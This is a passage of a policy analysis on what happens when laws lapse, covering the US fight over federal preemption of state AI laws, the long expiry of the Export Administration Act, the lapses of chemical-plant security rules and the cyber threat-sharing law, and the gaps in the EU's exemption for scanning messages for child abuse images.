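The argument is stronger for the models themselves, because a developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere. The strictest state can in effect set the rule for people who never elected its legislators. Obernolte and Trahan argue in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that the risks also cross state lines, and that a framework written by both parties could survive changes of administration. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supports their draft, fears that "fifty different state laws" would slow American companies in the race with China, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the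 Great American AI Act* (2026). Small companies may also struggle to track all these laws without the lawyers that large companies can pay for.

Defenders of state laws answer that three states have passed laws requiring developers of the most advanced models to report safety incidents, while Congress has passed none. The three laws, in California, New York and Illinois, are similar, which limits the differences between state rules for these models. The federal draft borrowed most of its duties from them. States can also test ideas before the whole country adopts them, as Illinois did with mandatory audits. Within two years, Colorado corrected a law that its own governor considered too burdensome.

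Colorado's experience also supports the case for overriding state laws, because companies there have had to prepare for three start dates and two different laws. But developers' wish for one set of rules is a reason to pass a federal standard, and it does little to justify suspending state laws before that standard exists. A moratorium would give companies uniformity by leaving them with no specific rules. It might also delay the standard, since companies that no longer face state laws would have less reason to press Congress for one.

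The Great American AI Act's distinction between development and use is sensible in principle. The case for a single national rule is strong when it covers how developers test models. It is much weaker when it covers how an employer in Denver treats job applicants, because employers already deal with employment laws that vary by state.

### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). A bill that overrides state AI laws without imposing federal duties now has little chance of passing. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) notes that members of the new Congress want stricter regulation but that Trump can veto it. Londono sees this as an opening for light regulation that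 both sides could accept. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) describes the White House as sceptical of strict requirements on companies.

The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on 23 July, the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January, it will expire, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would replace the override with a federal floor, letting states keep any law more protective than the federal one. This would close most of the gap that an override could open, but companies would again face different rules in different states, and someone would have to decide which state laws count as more protective.

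Executive Order 14365 and its task force remain in place because they do not depend on Congress. As of 29 November, no court had ruled on whether federal law preempts a state AI law, and the FTC's policy statement was still a proposal. Unless a court intervenes, Colorado's new law and California's regulations will take effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's RAISE Act.

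## US export controls without a statute, 1994 to 2018

The AI cases are still unfolding, but the longest US example of regulations outliving their statute ended in 2018. The Export Administration Act of 1979 let the president restrict exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. Its sunset clause left it expired for just over 23 of the 24 years from August 1994 to August 2018. Presidents kept its regulations in force by declaring the expiry a national emergency. Exporters' duties stayed much the same, but the government lost some of its power to punish violations, and Congress never completed the review that the sunset clause was meant to force.

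### A law with an end date

Congress adopted its first comprehensive peacetime export controls in 1949 with an end date, and set a new one each time it renewed or rewrote them. When the administration asked for a permanent law in 1977, the House International Relations Committee refused because it felt that such important legislation "should be periodically reviewed", according to the D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals' 2003 ruling in *Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control v. United States Department of Commerce*.

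The committee expected lapses and wrote that, if one occurred, the president could declare an emergency and continue the regulations under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which Congress passed that year. During a declared emergency, IEEPA lets the president regulate or block most transactions in which foreigners have an interest. In 1976 Gerald Ford had kept the regulations in force during a lapse by using an older wartime law, the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917.

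| Statute expired | Renewed or replaced | Days without a statute |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 1976 (an earlier Act, of 1969) | 22 June 1977 | 265 |
| 14 October 1983 | 5 December 1983 | 52 |
| 30 March 1984 | 12 July 1985 | 469 |
| 30 September 1990 | 27 March 1993 | 909 |
| 30 June 1994 | 5 July 1994 | 5 |
| 20 August 1994 | 13 November 2000 | 2,277 |
| 20 August 2001 | 13 August 2018 | 6,202 |

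*The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021) lists the emergency order that covered each of these lapses. The November 2000 renewal moved the statute's expiry date from August 1994 to August 2001, which formally covered the previous six years but left only nine months to run.

### Why Congress did not renew it

Almost everyone in Congress wanted to change the Act, which dated from the Cold War, but disagreed about how. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Export Administration Act* (2010), one camp wanted looser controls so that American companies could compete abroad, and the other feared that looser controls would arm hostile states.

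In July 1996 the House passed a full rewrite of the export control law, but a Senate committee held one hearing on it and took no further action. In September 1999 the Senate Banking Committee approved a different bill by 20 votes to 0. Several senators then raised concerns about national security, and the full Senate did not act on the bill.

The closest attempt at a new statute began in 2001. The Senate passed a bill by 85 votes to 14 on 6 September. A House committee had already attached 35 amendments to its own version, and the House Armed Services Committee changed it further in March 2002. The Bush administration supported the Senate's bill and opposed the House's revisions, and the full House never voted.

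The House and Senate bills differed mainly over who could block an export. *Export Controls* (Christoff, 2002), GAO testimony for the Armed Services Committee, compared them. Under the House bill, Commerce needed both the State and Defense Departments to agree before it could change the list of controlled goods, while under the Senate bill it needed only Defense. The House bill also required officials to presume that some licences should be refused, for instance those for buyers in countries developing weapons of mass destruction outside the international control agreements. It let officials add up to 60 days to the usual 30-day review of a difficult application.

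Both bills would have let Commerce remove goods from the list on its own if they were already on sale in large volumes. Industry saw this as one of the main benefits of a new law, but some members of Congress feared it would lift controls on large amounts of sensitive technology, and the dispute helped stall the talks.

The statute's expiry put little pressure on either camp to compromise. A member of Congress who disliked the available bill could let it fail, knowing that the president's order would keep the existing controls in place. The 1977 committee had wanted both a regular review and a safeguard against gaps, but the safeguard probably made the review easier to put off.

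### How the emergency bridge worked

On 17 August 2001, three days before the Act expired, George W. Bush signed Executive Order 13222. IEEPA requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy. Bush declared an emergency, identifying the coming absence of an export control law as the threat, and directed the Commerce Department to enforce the regulations as if they were still "in full force and effect". From 20 August, Commerce imposed licence requirements and penalised violations under IEEPA.

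The president must also report such an emergency to Congress, as Clinton did in *Message to the Congress on Continuation of Export Control Regulations* (1994) for a lapse that lasted five days. An emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* describes the annual notices that kept the export control emergency in force until the 2018 law. Export Law Blog joked that Commerce's export bureau would have had to close without them.

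The rules kept changing after the statute lapsed. In December 1995 President Clinton set deadlines for licence decisions by executive order, and in March 1996 the Commerce Department reorganised all of the export regulations. Between 1995 and 2002 presidents raised the speed at which a computer needed a licence for export to many countries from 2,000 million to 190,000 million theoretical operations per second. Commerce received more than 11,000 licence applications for computer hardware in 1993 and 14 in 2003.

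### Weaker penalties until 2007

The clearest loss was in fines. Violations during a lapse fell under IEEPA's penalties, which Congress had not designed for export controls. *The Export Enforcement Act of 2007*, a government fact sheet, compares them with those in the expired Act. The later figures below come from the two Congressional Research Service reports.

| Maximum penalty | Expired Act | IEEPA until March 2006 | IEEPA after October 2007 | 2018 law |
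|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil fine per violation | $11,000, or $120,000 for national security violations | $11,000 | $250,000 | $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater |
| Criminal fine for a company | $1 million or five times the value of the exports, whichever is greater | $50,000 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Criminal penalty for a person | $250,000 and 10 years in prison | $50,000 and 10 years | $1 million and 20 years | $1 million and 20 years |

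A company that made ten shipments in breach of national security controls risked $1.2 million in civil fines while the Act was in force, and $110,000 under IEEPA. The difference in criminal fines was smaller than it appears in the table, because a general law on criminal fines let courts fine a company up to $500,000, or twice the gain or loss if that was more.

Congress raised IEEPA's civil maximum to $50,000 in March 2006 and passed a larger increase that Bush signed on 16 October 2007. The maximum civil penalty for the same ten shipments was now $2.5 million. By then the Act had been out of force for most of the previous 13 years. After 2007 IEEPA's penalties were harsher than the Act's in most respects, but a company convicted over a very large shipment could still have faced a higher fine under the Act, which allowed fines of five times the value of the exports.

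### Agents and prosecutors

Commerce's enforcement agents lost their police powers when the Act expired. They had to become special deputy US marshals to make arrests, conduct searches and carry firearms. The Congressional Research Service describes this as a complication that used resources better spent on enforcement. In 2005 a presidential commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction concluded that Commerce's export bureau needed stronger powers.

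In interviews for GAO's *Export Controls* (2006), Commerce officials said they had difficulty persuading federal prosecutors to take cases under regulations whose statute, the Export Administration Act, had lapsed. Officials from Commerce, Homeland Security and Justice all told GAO that they supported renewing the Act.

The lapse made export cases, which were already difficult, harder to prosecute, but the number lost because of it is unknown. Prosecutors still won some cases. GAO found that more than 40 people and companies were convicted of over 100 export crimes in fiscal year 2005, though that figure includes arms exports under a separate law. GAO also identified obstacles unrelated to the lapse, such as proving that an exporter broke the law on purpose and getting rival agencies to share information.

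### Secrecy and the courts

Exporters give Commerce details of their customers and technology when they apply for a licence. Section 12(c) of the Act made this information confidential, but IEEPA has no such clause. In July 1999 the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a research group that tracks the spread of weapons, requested records of applications made since 1995 to export to China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia. Commerce released totals and withheld the rest.

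The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold records that a statute specifically exempts. The Wisconsin Project argued that no such statute had been in force when the exporters applied or when it made its request. In January 2003 the D.C. Circuit ruled for Commerce by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that Congress had protected licence data in every version of the Export Administration Act and had passed IEEPA expecting presidents to use it when that Act lapsed. It concluded that these laws together showed that Congress had decided to keep the data secret.

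Judge Raymond Randolph dissented, writing that "The statute has expired but its legislative history is good law." He pointed out that IEEPA does not mention the Export Administration Act, and that the 1977 committee report discussed preserving regulations, not the Act's secrecy clause. He argued that an executive order could not turn expired legislation into a statute. Randolph's reading fits the wording of the disclosure law better, but it would have exposed data that companies had supplied on a promise of secrecy.

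Exporters' groups had filed a brief supporting Commerce. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Department Welcomes Court Decision on Export Data Confidentiality* (2003) warned that disclosure could have helped weapons programmes and harmed American firms. An appeals court in Atlanta had reached the same result in 2001, so the secrecy rule survived after years of litigation.

The right to appeal Commerce's export penalties directly to the D.C. Circuit ended when the Act expired. Commerce fined Micei International, a Macedonian supplier of sporting and military goods, $126,000 for transactions in 2003 and suspended its export privileges for five years. Commerce's regulations still directed appeals to the D.C. Circuit, as the Act had. In *Micei International v. Department of Commerce* (2010), that court held that only Congress can give a federal court jurisdiction, and that IEEPA had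 not let the president do so. It sent the case to a lower court.

The same principle helped exporters in one way. The Act had exempted most of Commerce's decisions from court review, and the president could not extend that exemption by order either.

### How the lapse looked abroad

In the 1990s and 2000s the United States urged Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and China to strengthen their export control laws. Critics argued that Washington had little credibility in asking when its own law had expired. The 2007 fact sheet made the same complaint about American efforts to promote UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which calls on countries to control materials for weapons of mass destruction. These are American accounts of foreign opinion, and they name no government that refused to act because of the lapse. The damage to American credibility is plausible but much less well documented than the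 weaker fines.

### A permanent emergency

The sunset clause was supposed to make Congress vote regularly on whether the controls should continue. Under the emergency, they continued unless Congress voted to stop them, and the president could veto that vote. Presidents renewed the emergency every year, using a power meant for extraordinary threats to make up for Congress's failure to pass a bill. Export Law Blog also questioned how far a president could revive a scheme that Congress had declined to revive.

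Congress was still involved. It had anticipated the arrangement in 1977, and it strengthened IEEPA's penalties in 2007. It also legislated on particular exports during the lapses. A defence law for 1998 required the president to report to Congress before raising the limits on computer exports, and another moved the licensing of commercial satellites from the Commerce Department to the State Department starting in March 1999. But Congress passed no law on the system as a whole, and never settled how much say the Defense and State Departments should have.

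Defenders of the bridge can reply that regulated firms saw almost no gap. Exporters used the same control list and applied to the same office the day after the Act expired as they had the day before. In the 2008 fiscal year, the seventh full year of the last lapse, Commerce reviewed 21,213 applications, approved 84% and denied 177. In the terms used for the AI cases, the legal gap was only in the statute behind the regulations.

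This reply is convincing about continuity, which matters when the alternative is unlicensed sales of weapons technology, but it does not address the complaint about consent. Firms also wanted a new Act because the bridge kept the old controls without adding the broader relief for mass-market goods that industry had hoped to write into law.

### The Export Control Reform Act of 2018

Congress replaced the Act on 13 August 2018, as part of the annual defence authorisation law. By then concern about China had given members a shared reason to legislate. Edward Royce, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the bill would close gaps that could let artificial intelligence and advanced semiconductors reach potential adversaries such as Beijing.

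The new law repealed the 1979 Act and kept the existing regulations in force until Commerce changed them. Pending licence applications and enforcement cases also continued, so the change of statute opened no gap of its own. Commerce's agents regained the power to make arrests, execute warrants and carry firearms, and gained authority to run undercover operations. Commerce must require licences for exports of newly identified "emerging and foundational" technologies to countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Congress told the president to keep using IEEPA, an emergency powers law, for the old Act's sanctions against the spread of weapons.

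Unlike its predecessors, the 2018 law has no expiry date, most likely because of the old law's history. The old law's first three lapses after 1985 ended in short extensions without an overhaul, and the fourth lasted almost 17 years. The expiry date had created legal doubt and weakened enforcement without producing the review it was meant to guarantee. Today's controls on AI chips rest on the 2018 law, so they don't depend on a yearly emergency notice.

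Making the export control law permanent in 2018 also removed some routine scrutiny. The 1979 Act had required the administration to renew foreign policy controls every year and to report to Congress on how they served that policy. The Commerce Secretary also had to testify on them at least once a year. Fergusson and colleagues note that the 2018 law dropped these requirements. Congress can still amend the law at any time, but no deadline now requires it to review the law.

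## Chemical plant security and cyber threat sharing after their laws expired

Exporters' duties continued after their statute expired because the president could use emergency powers. Two later programmes had sunset clauses but no such fallback. The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, a set of security rules for sites that hold dangerous chemicals, expired on 28 July 2023, and Congress has not restored them. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from lawsuits when they pass on information about cyberattacks, expired on 30 September 2025. Congress has revived it twice, for a few months each time.

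### What chemical plants had to do

The Department of Homeland Security introduced the standards in 2007, on Congress's instructions, to stop terrorists from stealing or releasing dangerous chemicals. They covered more than 300 substances, many of them common in industry, according to Williams Mullen's *EPA Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Lapse* (2024). A facility that acquired more than a set quantity of one, such as 500 pounds of the poison gas phosgene, had 60 days to report it in an online survey. The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) used these surveys to identify high-risk facilities, which numbered about 3,200 of some 45,000 in 2023, according to GAO's *Chemical Security* (September 2026).

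A high-risk facility had to write a security plan that met 18 standards on matters such as fences, computer security and incident reporting. It could choose its own measures, but CISA had to approve the plan and aimed to inspect the site every two years. The facility also had to check staff and unescorted visitors against the government's terrorist watchlist. Private companies can't search the list themselves, so the facility could, for instance, send the names to CISA.

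The programme relied more on correcting problems than on penalties. *State of Chemical Security* (Murray, 2023), a presentation by the head of CISA's chemical security work, reports 14,105 inspections since 2008 but only 108 enforcement actions. About 35% of compliance inspections led to a fix on site or an order to make one.

### How the renewal failed

On 25 July 2023, two days before the programme's authority expired, the House voted 409–1 to extend it for two years. The next day Gary Peters, the Michigan Democrat who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican on the same committee, objected. The exchange appears in the Congressional Record under *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024* (2023) because it interrupted the debate on that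 bill.

Paul complained that the committee had held no hearing on whether the programme worked. He argued that owners would secure their plants anyway to protect their investment and because insurers insist on it. He offered to let the extension pass if the Senate attached a bill requiring a check of every new proposal for overlap with existing programmes. Peters refused to let the programme expire over "a completely unrelated bill", and the Senate adjourned soon afterwards.

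Senate leaders could have brought the extension to the floor through the ordinary process, but that takes a lot of debating time. Chemical Facility Security News (2025), a specialist blog, judged that the bill would never be important enough to justify it. The other route was to add the extension to a larger bill in committee, which would have required the cooperation of the committee's leaders, including Paul.

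### What stopped, and what nobody counted

CISA cancelled its inspections and closed its online reporting system as soon as the chemical security law expired. Its roughly 100 inspectors could no longer process facilities' reports, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*, and moved to ChemLock, a voluntary advice programme. The regulations were not repealed, but facilities no longer had to follow their security plans or report new chemicals and security incidents.

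Murray (2024), in *State of Chemical Security*, gave CISA's figures for the first year:

| Subject | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections, plan approvals and enforcement actions | 0 | Count |
| Inspections missed | 1,650 | Estimate |
| Names not checked against the watchlist | 100,000 | Estimate |
| Facilities that would have reported their chemicals | 440 | Estimate |
| High-risk facilities with an undiscovered security gap | 577 | 35% of the missed inspections |

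Federal activity certainly fell, because CISA cannot inspect facilities without legal authority. The other figures are projected from earlier years and estimate the work CISA did not do, rather than any resulting harm. The figure of 577, for example, assumes that facilities would have failed inspections as often as before and that each inspection would have covered a different site. The 440 facilities were no longer required to report, so CISA cannot know who they are or whether the number is right.

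There is very limited evidence that companies deliberately dropped out. Slashdot, a technology news aggregator, repeats an unnamed official's account of one facility that stopped paying a fine of $40,000 a day. Murray's 2024 presentation lists reduced security staff and fewer incident reports among the effects on industry but gives no numbers. A manager at the chemical distributor Brenntag told Quartz that a company of its size would keep its security plans, but worried about firms under financial pressure.

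Over the life of the programme, CISA vetted about 500,000 people and found 13 on the terrorist watchlist, or one in 38,000. It had been checking 9,000 names a month, so it could expect a match roughly every four months. In November 2023, Murray (2023) wrote in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* that CISA would probably have found someone in the four months since the lapse. The past match rate implies a chance of about 60%, which supports the claim, but only narrowly. At the same rate, CISA would have missed nine or ten people by the end of November 2026. A match means that the government has linked someone to terrorism, not that the person was planning an attack on a chemical plant.

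There may never be better evidence of how ending the programme affected security. GAO found that CISA had not assessed this as of June 2026. GAO tried to analyse the old inspection data itself but judged it unreliable because CISA no longer maintains it properly.

The voluntary substitute has also shrunk. Between September 2024 and September 2025, the number of active CISA staff working on chemical security fell from 214 to 52, and the agency cut most ChemLock site assessments. This decline came from the administration's staff reductions and is separate from the effects of the lapse, though the two make each other worse. Plants that want help can now get less of it, and no plant has a duty to accept an inspector.

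GAO recommended that CISA offer watchlist checks to companies that want them. The old checks had cost only about $500,000 a year. DHS refused in August 2026, citing privacy, legal and resource problems, and asked GAO to close the recommendation. Congress had not restored the standards by 5 December 2026, 1,226 days after they expired.

### Legal protection for sharing cyber threats

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act (often called CISA 2015, and distinct from the agency CISA) lets companies voluntarily share signs of an attack, such as malicious software or the internet address it came from, with the government and each other. It protects companies from liability if they follow its rules. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), this includes liability under antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. Before sharing,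 a company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat.

Suppose a bank finds malicious software on its network and sends a sample to rival banks. While the Act is in force, a customer whose data was in the sample cannot successfully sue the bank for sharing it in line with the Act. During a lapse, the bank may still send the sample, but its lawyers have to consider privacy and antitrust law without that protection. The Act still protects information that companies shared before it expired.

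| Date | Event | New end date |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | Act expires; first lapse lasts 43 days | |
| 12 November 2025 | Stopgap funding law revives it | 30 January 2026 |
| 30 January 2026 | Act expires; second lapse lasts 4 days | |
| 3 February 2026 | Funding law revives it | 30 September 2026 |
| 2 September 2026 | Stopgap funding law extends it before it expires | 11 December 2026 |

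Congress first revived the cyber information-sharing law through *Public Law 119-37* (2025), which ended a government shutdown. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported the latest end date. *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) counts two lapses. The lapses total 47 of the 431 days between the first expiry and 5 December 2026.

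A long extension has support in both parties. The House Homeland Security Committee unanimously approved one through 2035, and Peters has sponsored two similar bills in the Senate. But Paul, who now chairs the Senate committee, will accept a long extension only with an amendment that stops officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that business groups asked Congress in November 2026 to put a ten-year renewal in the annual defence bill instead. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would also extend the law through fiscal 2035 (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026).

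The evidence on whether sharing fell is one practitioner's impression, which mostly suggests that it did not. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call in October 2026 that there had not been "too much change" in sharing. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from joining in. This is plausible, but no figures support it, and the alliance's members had already decided to share. His remark also covers a year in which the law was in force for all but 43 days, so it is little evidence of what companies did during the lapse. Daniel did say that CISA was sending companies fewer alerts, which he attributed to cuts in staff and funding.

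### Why one programme stopped and the other carried on

The chemical programme depended on federal power to enter plants and demand documents, so inspections ended the day that power expired, whatever the companies wanted. Companies never needed the government's permission to share threat information, so each company's lawyers could decide whether losing the legal protection mattered. Companies that already belonged to a sharing group still had their contracts and habits after the law expired. They could also reasonably expect Congress to restore the law, and one of Peters's bills would have backdated the protection to cover the lapse.

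The expiry dates also mattered, because Congress usually has to pass a funding bill by 30 September, the last day of the government's financial year. The cyber law expired that day, so its supporters could attach an extension to the funding bill even though Paul was blocking a standalone extension. The chemical programme expired in late July, when no such bill was due. Chemical Facility Security News (2023) points out that the House extension of the programme originally had an end date that would have let later renewals be attached to funding bills, until a committee changed it to 27 July 2025.

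### Did the deadlines force a review?

Supporters of sunset clauses argue that an end date makes legislators review a law that would otherwise continue whether or not it worked. Paul relied on this argument in 2023, complaining that Congress tends to "reauthorize things without ever examining whether they work". GAO had found issues worth examining in 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). GAO compared the chemical standards with eight other federal programmes and found some overlapping requirements in six of them, as well as possible gaps where the law exempted certain facilities.

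A hearing could also have tested Paul's claim that plants would protect themselves without regulation. CISA's figures suggest that many would have done less. Facilities increased their security measures by 58% between their first plans and the ones CISA approved, and 75% planned new measures to meet its standards. These figures come from the regulator itself, and the extra measures may not all have been worth their cost, which a review could examine.

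The deadline prompted almost no review. The House committee's only amendment to the chemical bill changed its end date, and the Senate's consideration consisted of two senators objecting to each other's requests. Expiry then made it harder to review later whether the programme should come back, because CISA stopped collecting the data and let the old records deteriorate.

The cyber law did somewhat better. The House committee's bill changes some of the law's terms, so the deadline led some members to reconsider them. In the Senate, however, Paul cancelled a 2025 meeting at which, according to Peters, the committee was expected to take up the renewal. Congress has since moved the end date three times in funding laws, which leave little room to debate the details of cyber policy.

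Paul used each deadline to ask for a change on another subject. Any senator can do this when a popular programme is about to expire and its supporters have run out of time. With no end date, the same objection would have left the existing law in force. Because the chemical standards had one, they lapsed even though 409 House members had voted for them.

Defenders of sunset clauses can reply that Congress is at fault for starting too late, and that ending a programme is sometimes the right result. A sunset clause would work better if Congress began its review a year or two before the deadline. But Congress had not formed that habit after four earlier extensions of the chemical programme, and the export control law had gone through the same cycle since the 1970s.

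Longer extensions mean fewer crises but also fewer occasions for review. Daniel prefers a medium-term renewal of the cyber law as it stands, to give Congress time to update it for AI. One update could cover information about distillation attacks, in which someone copies an AI model by training another on its answers. Paul will lose the chair in January 2027, when Democrats take control of the Senate. The committee's second most senior Democrat, Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, co-sponsors Peters's ten-year extension, but any senator, including Paul, could still block a quick vote on it.

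## The EU law that let companies scan messages for child abuse images

A lapse in EU law produced figures on its effects, whereas nobody counted whether companies shared less when the US law on sharing cyber threats lapsed. On 21 December 2020, companies that voluntarily scanned private messages for images of child sexual abuse lost their clear legal basis for doing so in the EU, and a temporary exemption restored it only on 2 August 2021. Reports about the EU to the American clearing house for this material fell by 58% in the first 18 weeks of the lapse. The exemption expired on 3 April 2026 and a new one came 118 days later, but by June German police had seen no comparable fall.

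### How a telecoms law reached messaging apps

The ePrivacy Directive of 2002 protects the confidentiality of electronic communications and bars providers from monitoring messages without users' consent. Until 21 December 2020 it covered phone companies and internet providers but not messaging apps, webmail or internet calls, so only the GDPR limited scanning on those services. On that date, the EU's telecoms code, adopted in December 2018, widened the definition of a communications service to include them. The directive uses the same definition, so its confidentiality rules began to cover them too.

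Legislators had two years to write an exception for scanning, but the Commission proposed one only in September 2020. A parliamentary committee approved it on 7 December, but negotiators failed to agree before the end of the year. The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC, 2022), which collects technology companies' reports of abuse material through its CyberTipline, said the effect on scanning was unintended.

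Even supporters of scanning disagree about whether it became illegal. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on a temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026) says that without an exemption or a national law, providers can no longer rely on the GDPR to continue scanning. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that compiles hashes of known abuse images, says in *EU Failure on Child Safety* that the law does not explicitly prohibit detection but leaves companies without a clear legal basis.

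### How the scanning works

Companies find known abuse images with software that converts each picture or video into a hash, a digital signature that cannot be used to reconstruct the original. The software then compares this hash with those of material that analysts have already confirmed as abuse. Some hashes match only identical copies of a file, while others, such as those made by Microsoft's PhotoDNA, still match after small changes like resizing.

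A picture that nobody has catalogued has no hash to match, so some companies also use classifiers, AI models that estimate how likely a new picture is to show abuse. Other classifiers look for signs that an adult is grooming a child, such as a large age difference between two people exchanging messages. The company sets the score at which the software flags something. Setting it lower catches more abuse but also sends more innocent material to human reviewers.

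Neither method works on a company's servers if the messages have end-to-end encryption, because only the sender's and recipient's devices can read them.

### One company stopped and reports halved

Google, LinkedIn, Microsoft, Roblox and the social app Yubo publicly committed in December 2020 to continue scanning, and Snap soon made a similar commitment. A statement on NCMEC's page says that the overlapping laws had created "significant ambiguity" and that keeping existing safety commitments was the only responsible course. Facebook, however, switched off its scanning of private messages in the EU. A participant in a July 2021 webinar asked NCMEC about the effect of this "shutdown" (Safe Online, *12th SO Global Knowledge Exchange Webinar Recap July 2021*, 2021).

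Facebook's decision mattered more than all the others because of Facebook's size. The European Commission's *Report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025) gives company figures for 2023, when Facebook's parent, Meta, was scanning again. Meta identified 3.6 million items of abuse material from EU users, Microsoft about 9,000, Google 1,558 and LinkedIn two. The companies count differently, and Meta's figure exceeds NCMEC's total of 3.44 million files for the EU that year, so only the rough proportions are useful.

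NCMEC compared the number of EU-related reports before and after 21 December 2020. Reports were down 46% after three weeks, 51% after six and 58% after 18, by late April 2021. Advocates sometimes apply the 58% figure to the whole gap, which lasted 32 weeks.

The annual totals support the finding:

| | 2020 | 2021 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports worldwide | 21,751,085 | 29,397,681 | +35% |
| Reports concerning the EU | 1,046,350 | 555,831 | −47% |
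| Files in the EU reports | 4,265,151 | 1,783,478 | −58% |

If EU reports had grown at the worldwide rate, there would have been about 1.4 million in 2021. The actual number was 61% lower.

NCMEC acknowledges that many factors affect the data. According to its *Briefly*, the decline continued through 2021, even after the exemption took effect that August. Companies that had switched off their tools may have needed time to restart them. The number of files in EU reports also fell by 49% between 2022 and 2024, while the exemption was in force. But a 46% fall within three weeks, while worldwide reports were rising, is hard to explain without the change in the law and Facebook's response to it.

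The 58% figure measures detection, and abuse itself may have risen, fallen or stayed the same. ECLAG (2026), a coalition of child rights groups, attributes the drop to weaker detection, not less abuse. The figure also doesn't show how many children went without help. According to NCMEC, companies removed images of one abused infant in Germany more than 1,900 times, so a thousand missing reports could concern anywhere from one child to a thousand. The number of victims police identified would be a better measure, but the Commission found that many member states sent these statistics late, incomplete or not at all.

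### A temporary law and its second expiry

Regulation (EU) 2021/1232 exempted voluntary scanning from the directive's confidentiality rules if companies used the least intrusive technology available, limited errors, let users complain and published yearly figures. The regulation was to last three years while legislators worked on a permanent law. In May 2022 the Commission proposed one that would have let authorities order companies to scan, and member states argued over it for three and a half years. Meanwhile, legislators extended the exemption once, to 3 April 2026.

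On 19 December 2025, 105 days before the new expiry date, the Commission proposed extending the law by another two years. That left less than half the time legislators took to postpone the AI Act's high-risk duties. The Council accepted the proposal unchanged, but on 11 March Parliament voted 458 to 103 for a shorter and narrower extension, as Agence Europe's *European Parliament approves Commission's proposal to extend ePrivacy Directive derogation* (2026) reports. Parliament's version would have ended in August 2027 and let companies look for new images or grooming only after a specific report. Talks failed five days later. On 26 March, Parliament rejected the Commission's proposal by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions, according to its *Child sexual abuse online* (2026).

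The Council revived the extension as its own position on 2 July, which sent it to a second reading in the Parliament. At that stage the Council's text becomes law unless a majority of all members votes to reject or amend it. Meister (2026), in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*, had called the plan unprecedented and criticised the Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, for trying to bring back a law that members had voted down. On 9 July the Parliament amended the text to exclude encrypted messages. The Council approved the amended version on 23 July, and the new exemption took effect on 31 July and lasts until 3 April 2028.

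### Why the second lapse was different

Child protection groups and police expected reports to fall as they had in 2021. Eurochild's *Joint Statement on the end of EU legal basis to detect CSA* (2026) warned that reports would "drop dramatically", and Germany's federal police, the BKA, also predicted a drastic decline.

The day after the expiry, however, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap announced they would keep scanning, according to Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue* (2026). In June the BKA was still receiving more than 10,000 reports a month from NCMEC. Meister published the monthly figures, which had dipped slightly, but the BKA said such numbers often fluctuate and it could not establish a link with the lapse.

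| | First gap | Second gap |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 21 December 2020 to 2 August 2021 | 4 April to 31 July 2026 |
| Length | 224 days | 118 days |
| Facebook's owner | Stopped scanning messages | Continued |
| Others that said they would continue | Google, LinkedIn, Microsoft, Roblox, Snap, Yubo | Google, Microsoft, Snap |
| Reports | EU total down 58% in 18 weeks | German total down slightly by June |

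The German figures cover one country and less than three months, so they cannot rule out a fall elsewhere. But they fit the explanation that the outcome depended mainly on what the largest company did.

Every company that scanned messages without clear permission risked fines or lawsuits over its users' privacy, but if it stopped, it would leave abuse material in circulation and be blamed for it. Facebook may have been cautious in 2020 because it had more messages at stake than the other companies and Ireland's data protection authority already had several open investigations of it.

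Meister reports that in 2026 the companies relied legally on the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms that did not exist in 2020, and on their own terms of service. Neither is a secure basis, because the Act leaves the ePrivacy Directive's rules intact and a user who accepts terms of service cannot consent for the other person in the conversation. The new exemption does not expressly legalise scanning during the 118-day gap either, so companies that continued still face some legal risk.

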